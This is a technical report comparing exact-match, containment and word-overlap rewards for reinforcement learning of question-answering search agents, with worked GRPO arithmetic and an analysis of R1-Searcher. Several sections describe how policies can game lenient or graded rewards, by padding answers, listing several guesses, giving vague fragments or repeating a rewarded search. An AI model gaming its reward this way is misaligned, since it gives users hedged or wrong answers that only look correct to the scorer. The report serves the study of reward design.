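# Partial-credit and all-or-nothing rewards in short-answer reinforcement learning

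## How short answers are scored and turned into a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of worked examples. The model makes an attempt, a program scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For language models, the method has had its clearest successes in mathematics and programming, where a program can check a final number or run the code. Short factual questions seem just as easy to check, because a program can compare the model's answer with a reference answer of a few words (also called the gold answer).

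An answer can be correct without matching the reference answer exactly. "June 20, 1837" and "20 June 1837" are the same date, but "20 June 1830", which differs from the second by only one digit, is a different date. A strict scoring rule gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Other rules accept any answer that contains the reference, or give partial credit for the reference words it includes. The model learns only from these scores, so the choice of rule affects what it learns. Researchers who have compared the rules have reached contradictory results.

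### The setting

Researchers call the model under training the policy, and one complete attempt at a question a rollout. In much of this work, the policy can search as well as reason. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system as a decision-maker that chooses when to search, how to word the query and how to use the results. The policy writes some reasoning and then a query. Generation stops while a retriever fetches a few passages and adds them to the text, and then the policy continues. The rollout ends when the policy gives an answer or runs out of budget. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) states that each rollout gets one score between 0 and 1, which depends only on the final answer and the reference answers, and that no intermediate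 step gets its own score.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reward only an exact match on the final answer, a strict recipe that later papers copy or dispute. They left out a format reward, a small bonus for laying out the rollout correctly, because their policy already kept to the layout well. They also left out a learned reward model, a second neural network that estimates how good an answer is, because they considered language models sensitive to the form of the reward in large-scale training and wanted to avoid the added computation and complexity.

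One example in the Search-R1 paper asks in what city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi". A model trained without a search engine misidentified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The Search-R1 policy looked up the perfume, found Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace, searched once more to check, and answered "McComb, Mississippi", which scores 1. If it had answered "McComb, Mississippi, USA" after the same three searches, it would have scored 0, the same as "Houston".

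The strict reward still trained a working search agent. A 7-billion-parameter base model trained with it averaged 0.431 exact match over seven question sets, against 0.304 for a model of the same size that retrieved passages once and had no such training. But because this reward scores only the final answer, it can leave faulty searches uncorrected. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined a 3-billion-parameter policy trained on exact match and found that 23.36% of its rollouts skipped the search, repeated a query or issued an invalid one. Any other rule that scores only the final answer presumably has the same problem.

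Seven question sets recur across this literature. Most questions in three of them require only a single fact. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Natural Questions as a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with documents containing the evidence. PopQA questions ask for one property of a named thing, such as who wrote the Gemma Doyle trilogy.

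The other four are multi-hop, meaning the result of one lookup supplies the subject of the next. HotpotQA's two-hop questions draw on more than one document. 2WikiMultiHopQA connects facts across Wikipedia articles, for instance to find a princess's maternal grandfather. MuSiQue chains two to four single-fact questions, and Jayadas and colleagues treat it as the hardest of the seven. Bamboogle is a small set of two-hop questions that a model should not be able to answer from memory, such as which rocket launched the first spacecraft to approach Uranus.

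### The scoring rules

Every rule starts by normalising both strings so that trivial differences do not count. *AdaptR1* (2026), a paper on multi-hop question answering, lists the usual steps: lowercase the text, remove punctuation and even out the spaces. Many scorers also drop "a", "an" and "the", a convention that goes back to *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). *SQuAD* introduced a large reading-comprehension dataset and scored answers with the two metrics the field still uses, exact match and F1.

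Write *a* for the normalised answer and *g* for the normalised reference, |*a*| and |*g*| for their lengths in words, and *n* for the number of words they share. The rules are then:

- Exact match (EM) = 1 if *a* and *g* are identical, otherwise 0.
- Cover exact match (CEM) = 1 if *g* appears anywhere inside *a*, otherwise 0.
- Two-way substring match = 1 if *g* appears inside *a* or *a* appears inside *g*, otherwise 0.
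- Token recall = *n* / |*g*|, the share of the reference's words that the answer recovers.
- Token precision = *n* / |*a*|, the share of the answer's words that belong to the reference.
- Token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2*n* / (|*a*| + |*g*|).

"Token" here means a word between spaces, not the word fragments that language models read and write. *PiCA* (2026), another paper on training search agents, also gives the short form of F1. In this form, each extra word in the answer that is not in the reference adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. When a question has several references, the scorer compares the answer with each and keeps the best result. TriviaQA, for example, accepts both "Greenwich Palace" and "Palace of Placentia" as the birthplace of Henry VIII.

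Suppose the question is on what date Victoria became queen, and the only reference is "20 June 1837". Six possible answers score as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | EM | CEM | Two-way | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1837 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| June 20, 1837 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Victoria became queen on 20 June 1837 | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
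| 1837 | incomplete | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20 June 1830 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 20 June 1837, 26 June 1830 or 28 June 1838 | no commitment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

No column scores all six answers correctly. The date in American format scores 0 on every rule that compares whole strings and 1 on the rules that count words, because those ignore word order. F1 scores the answer with the wrong year (0.67) higher than a correct full sentence (0.60). CEM and recall give full marks to a list of three dates, two of which are wrong.

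Some of these numbers also depend on details that papers seldom discuss. *PiCA* and Wan and colleagues define F1 over sets of words, so a repeated word counts once, whereas Rajpurkar and colleagues count repeats. The list of dates, which contains "June" three times, scores 0.46 if repeats count and 0.55 if they do not. If a containment check compares characters instead of whole words, the answer "Tirana" counts as containing the reference "Iran".

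### Lenient rewards and graded rewards

People call both CEM and F1 "soft", but they differ in a way that matters for training. CEM and two-way match are lenient rewards, which are still 0 or 1 but accept more answers than exact match (EM) does. Recall and F1 are graded rewards, which can also take values in between, so an answer nobody would call correct can still receive some reward. If a lenient reward outperforms EM, the likely explanation is that EM was giving 0 to good answers. If a graded reward outperforms EM, the policy may also have learned from the difference between bad answers and less bad ones. An experiment that compares EM with F1 changes both leniency and grading at once, because F1 gives more reward to a correct answer written as a full sentence and also to a wrong date that shares words with the right one.

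Graded rewards are older than search agents. *DCN+* (Xiong, Zhong and Socher, 2017) used F1 as a reinforcement-learning reward on SQuAD. The standard training loss compared positions in the passage, so when the reference was "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017", the answer "Warriors" scored no better than "history". Removing the mixed objective, which added the F1 reward to the standard loss, lowered exact match by 0.7 points and F1 by 1.0. *R³* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) gave a reward of 2 for an exact match, the F1 score for partial overlap and −1 for no overlap. *Question Answering with Texts and Tables through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (José, Cação and colleagues, 2024) later reused this scheme with a milder penalty of −0.5. The 2017 systems copied each answer from a passage as one continuous span, so they had little room to pad it or string guesses together, unlike a language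 model that writes freely.

### False negatives and false positives

Exact match produces many false negatives (right answers scored as wrong) and very few false positives (wrong answers that earn reward). Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance on SQuAD by scoring people's answers against other people's. The humans scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and the gap came mostly from phrases that one person included and another left out, not from real disagreement. An exact-match reward would therefore have given nothing to roughly a quarter of the human answers.

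CEM removes the false negatives caused by extra words. *HiPRAG* (2025), a paper on making search agents more efficient, reports a manual check of 100 sampled answers in which CEM agreed with human judgement 98% of the time. This is good evidence for using CEM to evaluate a finished model, but weaker evidence for using it as a reward, because a policy rewarded for including the reference in its answers may move towards kinds of answers that were not in the sample. For example, "It was certainly not 20 June 1837" scores 1 because it contains the reference date, even though it denies that the date is correct.

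F1 produces both false positives and false negatives. Wan and colleagues compared it with a language model's verdicts on 1,176 answers and collected the failures. Among the false positives, "June 3, 1943" scored 0.67 against the reference "2 June 1943", and "Laurel McGraw Wagner" scored 0.67 against "Lauren McGraw Wagner". Among the false negatives, "Trojans" scored 0 against "the Trojan side", "Second" scored 0 against "2", and "56,000" scored 0 against "56000". Deleting the comma would have made the last pair match, so their normaliser must have done something else with it, perhaps replacing it with a space. A false negative can therefore come from one line of preprocessing code rather than from the choice between EM and F1.

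Some errors are in the references, and no matching rule can fix those. One question that Wan and colleagues discarded asks where in Thailand *The Beach* was filmed. The reference is "island Koh Phi Phi", but the crew also shot scenes in Phuket, Bangkok and Khao Yai National Park. Wan and colleagues used a language model to filter their training data for faults like this, and it removed 62% of the questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The filter may have been too strict, but the figure suggests that a good part of the noise in these rewards is unrelated to how the program compares strings.

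### From scores to an update

A score does nothing until the training algorithm compares it with some expectation. Jin and colleagues mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces rollouts that beat the prediction. They also tried Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with that network; Lin and colleagues note that the network often doubles the memory needed. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same question, five in the case of Search-R1, and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of rollout *i* is

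A*ᵢ* = (r*ᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The update then raises the probability of every token the policy wrote, including search queries, if the rollout's advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. To keep the steps small, a clip stops the objective from rewarding further change once a token's probability has moved by about 20%, and a penalty discourages drift from the original model. Retrieved passages are excluded from the update because the policy did not write them. When Jin and colleagues included them in PPO training, average exact match for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

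Take a group of five rollouts on the Victoria question. The last of them confuses her accession with her birthday.

| Answer | EM | Advantage | CEM | Advantage | F1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1837 | 1 | +2.00 | 1 | +1.22 | 1.00 | +1.38 |
| Victoria became queen on 20 June 1837 | 0 | −0.50 | 1 | +1.22 | 0.60 | +0.14 |
| 1837 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.82 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| 20 June 1830 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.82 | 0.67 | +0.35 |
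| 24 May 1819 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.82 | 0.00 | −1.71 |

Under exact match, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the one exact answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2. The correct sentence gets −0.5, so the update penalizes it as much as the birthday. CEM gives both correct answers positive advantages. Under F1, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.32. The correct sentence has a slightly positive advantage, but the wrong year has a larger one, and the update makes that wrong answer more likely.

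Whether partial credit helps a nearly correct answer depends on the rest of the group. Suppose the policy improves until four of its five rollouts give the correct answer, "20 June 1837", and the fifth gives "20 June 1830". Under F1 the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.67, and the wrong answer's advantage is −2.00, the same as under exact match. Partial credit makes no difference in this group because dividing by the standard deviation puts any two-valued set of rewards on the same scale. For the same reason, a binary reward of 1 and 0 has the same effect in GRPO as one of 1 and −1. Partial credit changes the update when no rollout is exactly right or when the wrong ones have different F1 scores, and both situations are most common early in training and on hard questions.

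A relative baseline can also discourage an acceptable answer. *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem when the baseline is the F1 score of the model's most likely answer. If that answer is "Denver Broncos" and matches the reference, a sampled "champion Denver Broncos" scores 0.8 against a baseline of 1, so training makes it less likely. The same can happen in GRPO, which uses the group's average score as the baseline.

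Implementations differ slightly in the denominator. Wan and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size. In a group of five, this shrinks every advantage by about 11% without changing its sign. They also add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero when all the rollouts in a group receive the same reward. In that case, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal, as happens under exact match when all five answers fail to match the reference.

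## What each scoring rule rewards when the model is unsure

With partial credit, the policy can learn from a group in which every answer is wrong. Partial credit also changes which answer has the highest expected reward when the policy is unsure, and sometimes that is a list of guesses or a fragment. Both effects follow from the formulas, and small examples can show them. Figures in these examples without a named source were calculated for this report, not measured.

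### How often a question teaches nothing

If the policy answers a question correctly with probability *p* and makes *G* independent attempts, all of them are right with probability *p*ᴳ and all are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ᴳ. Under a 0/1 reward, the chance of a zero-spread group is therefore *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ.

| Chance of a right answer | 5 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
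| 5% | 77% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% | 33% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Real training sets mix easy and hard questions, which makes zero-spread groups more common than they would be if every question had the average success rate. A policy that always solved half of its questions and never solved the others would have a 50% success rate, but every group would have zero spread. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with four rollouts each. At the model's initial accuracy of about 25%, the formula gives a zero-spread rate of 32%, but 69% of the 800 logged groups had zero spread, most of them because every answer was wrong. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated a rate of 44% for groups of eight on a set of 215,608 mathematics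 problems with known solve rates.

F1 can give different scores to the wrong answers in a group, as it did with the wrong dates for Victoria's accession, but only when the reference has several words. If the reference is "Paris", every answer without that word scores 0, so F1 separates the failed rollouts no better than exact match does. Partial credit therefore adds signal mainly for dates, full names and other longer answers.

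Larger groups or easier questions can also restore the signal. In the table, raising the group size from 5 to 16 on the hardest questions cuts the share of zero-spread groups from 77% to 44%. Keeping groups of 5 but switching to questions with a 20% success rate cuts it to 33%. When Nie and colleagues increased their group size from four to eight, with the same 0/1 reward, average test accuracy rose from 28.4% to 81.7%. The untrained model scored 25.5%. They also replaced the group average with a fixed baseline, which gave every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1. Accuracy then reached 73.8% with four rollouts.

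Those results are for mathematics, and larger groups need more computation. Very hard questions need especially large groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that a question with a 5% success rate needs 69 rollouts to produce 95% of the average update an unlimited group would give, while a question the policy gets right half the time needs 11. Still, the mathematics results make it harder to interpret any comparison of exact match with F1 at a single small group size. F1 may do better because word overlap is a useful guide to better answers, or only because it leaves fewer groups in which every answer gets the same reward. Jayadas and colleagues, who expected reward spread to matter and found exact match the worst of three rewards for a 0.8-billion-parameter model, used groups of five throughout.

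### How standardisation removes the discount

In standard GRPO, an answer that earns 0.3 often counts for as much as one that earns 1, because the algorithm divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If four of five rollouts score 0, the fifth gets the same advantage whether it scores 0.3 or 1.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
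|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.5 (four times), +2.0 | −0.06 (four times), +0.24 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.5 (four times), +2.0 | −0.20 (four times), +0.80 |

With division, the update reinforces the best wrong answer in the first group as strongly as the right answer in the second. On questions the policy never gets right, nothing in the group counteracts this, so the policy may learn to write wrong answers that contain more words from the reference answer.

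Dividing by the standard deviation matters much less for 0/1 rewards. In a group of five with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is either 0.40 or 0.49, so the division changes the scale of every update by a similar amount. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, prove that in groups of eight this scale varies by a factor of at most 1.51. They train models to recommend films and other items from Reddit replies, where a title's reward could be the share of people who suggested it. If one list in a group names a film that one person in 40 suggested and the other lists earn nothing, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had suggested the film. Li and colleagues call this a worst case. One of their models diverged in training with the averaged reward, but another, with a control on list length, did about as well with it as with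 a 0/1 reward.

The same thing happens when all the answers are right. If four rollouts give "20 June 1837" and the fifth gives "20 June 1837 AD", the fifth answer's advantage under F1 is −2.0, the same as if it had the wrong century. *CONCUR* (2026) shows that, in a group of eight, the advantage is the same whatever the size of the gap between the scores.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and penalised the length of its wrong answers. Even with a penalty weight of 0.01, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 65.8% over 1,200 steps. They attribute the fall to dividing by the spread of rewards in each group, which gives two wrong answers advantages of +1 and −1 however small the difference in their lengths. The evidence for that explanation is mixed, because one of their two runs with no penalty on wrong answers also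 collapsed. However, both of those runs rewarded short correct answers, which may have caused a similar problem.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, restores the discount. In the table, the answer with partial credit then has an advantage of 0.24 and the right answer has 0.80, which matches the original ratio of 0.3 to 1, but the advantage for partial credit is still positive. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, point out that subtracting the average of a poor group alone can give a wrong answer a positive advantage. They set a minimum score for correctness and never let the baseline fall below it, so that no answer under the minimum gets a positive advantage. This would be hard to do with F1 because the wrong date "20 June 1830" outscores a correct full sentence, so any minimum low enough to accept the sentence would also accept the wrong date.

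Dropping the division also reduces the influence of hard questions, which partial credit was supposed to help with. Bay and Yearick show that with 0/1 rewards, the size of an update is proportional to the group's standard deviation in GRPO and to its square in Dr. GRPO. In a group of eight, a single right answer produces about 66% of the update from an even split with division, but only 44% without it. In their simulation, GRPO improved on the hardest questions while Dr. GRPO stalled.

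The better choice may depend on how noisy the reward is. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results with a graded, noisy reward from a learned model and made little difference with a sparse, noise-free one. F1 on short answers is probably closer to the noisy case, since word overlap measures correctness only roughly.

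### One guess, a list or a fragment

Suppose the policy has finished searching and is still unsure among three names, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The remaining 0.1 is spread over names it has not thought of. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) studies the general problem of finding the set of candidates with the highest expected score, given the probabilities and a rule for scoring sets. A longer list is more likely to include the right answer but is less precise, and the scoring rule determines how much the lost precision lowers the score.

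To keep the arithmetic simple, let the names be equally long and share no words, and let the policy separate them with commas, which normalisation removes. If each name has *L* words, a list of *n* names that includes the right one has *nL* words and shares *L* of them with the reference. Its F1 is 2*L* / (*nL* + *L*) = 2/(*n* + 1). The expected rewards are:

| Answer | EM | CEM, two-way match and recall | F1 |
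|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest name | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The two likeliest | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 × 2/3 = 0.47 |
| All three | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 × 1/2 = 0.45 |

Under CEM and recall, an extra guess never lowers the score, so the highest-scoring strategy is to list every candidate the policy can produce. Long answers and lists of guesses have appeared during training in two search-agent projects, MaskSearch and ZeroSearch.

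Under F1, listing more than one guess can raise the expected score, but only up to a point. Two guesses score higher on average than one whenever the second is more than half as likely to be correct as the first. Adding a third helps only if it is more than a third as likely as the first two combined. In this example, the third name would need a probability above 0.23, but it has 0.2.

Connecting words lower the score of a list, because normalisation keeps "or". If each name is one word, "A or B" has three words, and its expected F1 drops from 0.47 to 0.35, below the 0.40 for a single guess. With two-word names it is exactly 0.40, and with three-word names it is 0.42. Training on F1 therefore favours bare lists over readable ones, though a list with "or" scores higher when the names are longer.

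Under exact match, the policy earns the highest expected reward by giving the most likely name without a hedge. Adding "probably" to a correct two-word name lowers its score to 0 under exact match and 0.8 under F1, but leaves it at 1 under CEM. No rule rewards "I don't know" unless it happens to share a word with the reference, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

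The results differ again when the candidate answers share words. Suppose the policy puts all its probability on Victoria becoming queen in June 1837, but only 0.4 on the 20th and 0.3 on the 28th.

| Answer | EM | CEM | Two-way | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1837 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| June 1837 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 20 or 28 June 1837 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

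Two-way matching gives its full reward to "June 1837", which leaves out the one detail the policy was unsure about, and to "1837" alone. If the program compares characters instead of whole words, even the letter "e" gets the full reward, because it appears in "june". Under F1, "June 1837" and the full guess have the same expected reward when the policy is 40% sure of the day. Below that, leaving out the day has the higher expected reward, and it may also be the more honest answer for a reader. Listing both days does not raise the expected reward under F1, because an answer with the wrong day still gets credit for the month and year. In the last row, CEM gives a reward only if the 28th is correct, because "20 June 1837" does not appear as an unbroken string.

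These are expected rewards, and standardisation can make GRPO favour a different answer from the one with the highest expected reward. In the three-name example, suppose four rollouts give only the most likely name and the fifth lists the two most likely. If the first name is right, the F1 scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.67, and the list's advantage is −2.0. If the second name is right, only the list scores above 0, and its advantage is +2.0. Otherwise, every rollout scores 0. The first name is right more often than the second, so the list's average advantage is −0.2 and training discourages it, even though it has the higher expected F1. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the list's average advantage is +0.05 and training encourages it. The result also depends on the other rollouts. If the single guesses vary, training can favour the list even with the division.

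*AlphaBet* (2026) tests this kind of distortion on agents that forecast events. It rewards them with proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score when it reports the probabilities it actually believes. The forecasts became too extreme with standardisation. Removing it made the probabilities significantly better but did not significantly change how often the top forecast was correct.

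### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding extra rewards in reinforcement learning is called reward shaping, and there is a theory of when it is safe. Researchers learned early that it could backfire. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that when a learner was rewarded for reaching a place and lost nothing for leaving, it could collect more reward by returning repeatedly. Similarly, a search agent that received 0.1 each time its results contained the reference could collect more reward by repeating one successful search.

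Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. It assigns a number Φ(*s*), called the potential, to every state *s*. For a search agent, the state is the text so far, including the retrieved passages. A step from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns the extra reward

F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is 0.1 once the retrieved text contains the reference, and 0 before that. The first successful search earns 0.1, but repeating it earns 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

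When the extra rewards for a whole rollout are added up, the intermediate potentials cancel. Grześ writes the result as

shaped return = true return + γᴺΦ(*s*_N) − Φ(*s*₀),

where *s*₀ is the starting state and *s*_N the final one, after *N* steps. The starting potential is the same whatever the policy does, so it cannot affect which policy is best. The final potential can. In an example from Grześ, one goal has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With γ at 1, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 110 and 1,000, and the learner prefers the worthless goal. Setting the potential to zero wherever a rollout ends solves the problem. In the search example, the agent then gives back its 0.1 when it answers.

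Partial credit on a final answer cannot meet this condition. If exact match is the true reward, F1 is exact match plus an extra reward that arrives with the answer, such as 0.67 for "20 June 1830". That extra reward acts as the final potential, so setting it to zero would remove the partial credit. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus can change which course of action a learner prefers, so it does not help that the policy can collect the extra reward only once per rollout.

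Partial credit may be harmless even without the guarantee. When the policy is sure of the correct answer, it can give the reference, which earns the maximum score of 1 under both exact match and F1. The best answer differs between the two rules only when the policy is unsure, as with the list of two names. The guarantee would also preserve exact match's faults, including its score of 0 for "McComb, Mississippi, USA".

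Potential-based shaping would not affect GRPO when each rollout gets a single total score. All the rollouts in a group start from the same question, so with γ at 1 and a final potential of zero, shaping adds the same constant to every score, and subtracting the group average removes it. Shaping could help only an algorithm that credits individual steps. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes this kind of shaping for language models as spreading information about the outcome over earlier decisions without changing the final criterion.

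### The argument for graded credit in BOW

The argument for graded credit is that it gives the policy more to learn from. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, set it out in an appendix. They train a model to reason about the next word in a text. A second language model, which they leave unchanged, reads only this reasoning and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The reward is the probability it gives to the word that actually came next:

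R_soft = P(*w*\* | τ),

where *w*\* is the actual next word and τ is the reasoning. The binary alternative asks the policy to name one word and gives 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise.

Shen and colleagues argue for graded rewards in three steps. First, reasoning earns some reward whenever the scorer gives the actual next word any probability. In one example, a dehydrated marathon runner grabs a bottle of something at an aid station, and reasoning that narrows the next word to a drink can earn credit without settling on "water". Second, reasoning that makes the actual word more probable earns more, so the reward ranks partly informative attempts, whereas a binary reward treats all misses alike. Third, more rollouts therefore give useful feedback, and learning depends less on rare exact successes. Shen and colleagues call this an informal justification and say it does not guarantee that graded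 rewards are better in every case.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which applies poorly to word overlap. The scorer's probability at least estimates how strongly the reasoning points to the right word, whereas F1 only counts shared words. The first step does not fully hold even in the paper's own experiments, where the reward was 0 whenever the actual word was not among the scorer's 100 most likely words.

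They compared the two rewards on ten reasoning benchmarks with two models, and the models trained with the graded reward scored higher in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Part of the gap comes from binary training, which left both models below their untrained scores on every benchmark. The tasks also differed, as one policy had to name a word and the other had to describe the plausible candidates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the graded reward.

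When the policy is unsure, this graded reward, like exact match, is highest on average if the reasoning leads the scorer to put all its probability on the most likely word. For example, if three possible next words have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, putting all the probability on the first gives an expected reward of 0.40. Matching the true probabilities gives 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.29, plus at most 0.01 from the remaining words. Shen and colleagues saw something like this in training, where some of the reasoning named only a few candidates or restated the current most likely word in slightly longer prose. They added a penalty for reasoning that moved the scorer's prediction too far from the one it made after reading the original text.

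## R1-Searcher: exact match, containment and word overlap compared at 7 billion parameters

BOW compared a graded reward with a binary one on next-word prediction. A team at Renmin University of China made a similar comparison on multi-hop questions with R1-Searcher, a search agent they presented in March 2025. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately with exact match (EM), containment (CEM) and word overlap (F1) as the reward. F1 gave the best average score, 52.6% higher than exact match.

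F1 has since become the usual reward for search agents. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from exact match to "near-standard reliance on F1 scores", although F1 did worse than exact match in the paper's own PPO test. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) adopts F1 based on earlier work, apparently R1-Searcher and *ZeroSearch* (2025).

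The 52.6% is weak evidence for partial credit, because the containment reward gives none and achieved nearly the same gain.

### The training recipe

R1-Searcher trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, using reinforcement learning throughout and no worked examples of searching. The first stage taught the model to use the search tool by rewarding it for searching and following the required format, whether or not its answer was right. The second stage scored the answers, using 8,148 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA with 16 rollouts per question. A rollout that broke the format lost 2 points.

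The training algorithm was Reinforce++ (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It keeps GRPO's formula for the advantage but takes the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch instead of one question's group. A batch holds rollouts for many questions, often 1,024 or more rollouts. Before standardising, the algorithm subtracts from each reward a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

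Here, unlike in GRPO, a group in which every answer is wrong still affects the update, because all its rollouts score below the batch average. Exact match lowers the probability of all 16 rollouts about equally, while F1 can lower some less than others. The R1-Searcher comparison therefore provides little evidence about how much F1 helps GRPO by creating reward differences in groups where exact match gives every answer the same reward.

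Reinforce++ also gives a partial match a smaller advantage than a full match. Suppose the batch has a mean F1 of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A full match then has an advantage of +1.25, and an answer that scores 0.3 has −0.50, even if the other 15 answers to that question score 0. Under GRPO, that answer would have had the same advantage as a full match in its place. In this respect, F1 is less of a problem under Reinforce++, though it still reinforces some wrong answers. "20 June 1830", which scores 0.67 on the Victoria question, would have an advantage of +0.42.

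### What the comparison found

The team evaluated the three models on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. The averages below are containment scores, in per cent.

| Training reward | Possible values | Average CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | −1 or +1 | 39.7 |
| Containment | −1 or +1 | 59.5 |
| F1 | 0 to 1 | 60.6 |

The 52.6% is a relative gain, from 39.7 to 60.6. In absolute terms, F1 beat exact match by 20.9 points. Containment, which is all-or-nothing like exact match, beat it by 19.8 points, so most of the improvement did not require partial credit.

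F1 beat containment by only 1.1 points on average and scored lower on Bamboogle. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so each one is worth 0.8 points. In later work, the same group tested on 500 questions from each of the larger sets. If the March tests also used 500 from each, the sampling error on each three-set average would be about 1.8 points, which is more than the gap between F1 and containment.

However, the metric favours the containment-trained model because it does not penalise the long answers with extraneous content that the team observed after containment training. F1 training matched or slightly beat containment training on containment's own metric without that advantage. For someone who wants short answers, this is a better reason to choose F1 than the 1.1 points. But it is an argument for penalising extra words, which a reward can do without giving credit to wrong answers.

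### Where the exact-match model failed

The results for individual datasets do not fit well with one natural explanation for the low score after exact-match training, which is that the model found the right answers but worded them differently from the references.

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the exact-match reward did almost as well as the one trained with F1, scoring 55.0 against 58.0 on exact match. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored only 29.0 on both exact match and containment. Every exact match also counts as a containment match, so the equal scores mean that none of its other answers contained the reference answer with extra words around it. Some may have been right answers in another form, such as a date in a different order, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

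The averages suggest that the Bamboogle score was also low. An average of 39.7 over three sets means a total of 119.1. Subtracting 29.0 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and at least 55.0 for HotpotQA leaves at most about 35 for Bamboogle.

A later evaluation by the same group shows roughly how low the exact-match model's score of 29.0 is. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer agreed with the reference. By this measure, R1-Searcher answered 63.4% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly, while an instruction-tuned model of the same size, answering from memory without searching, got 26.8%. LLM judging is a different measure from containment, but the exact-match model seems to have ended up much closer to the model that could not search than to R1-Searcher.

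Strict scoring could still have caused this. If exact match rejected many correct answers during training, it also discouraged the searches that led to them, and the policy may have lost useful habits. Its answers at test time would then actually be wrong. The equal scores rule out extra words in the final answers as the explanation, but they don't show what happened during training.

Exact match does not always fail on 2WikiMultiHopQA. When Xu and colleagues reproduced Search-R1 at 7 billion parameters, with an exact-match reward and PPO, it scored 38.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 36.1 on HotpotQA. The model was trained only on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, yet it scored almost 10 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA than R1-Searcher's exact-match model, which was trained on questions from that dataset. The retrieval set-ups and test samples differed, so the size of the gap means little. Still,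 the result makes a bad run, or a bad interaction between exact match and R1-Searcher's training recipe, a more plausible explanation for R1-Searcher's low score than a general defect in exact match.

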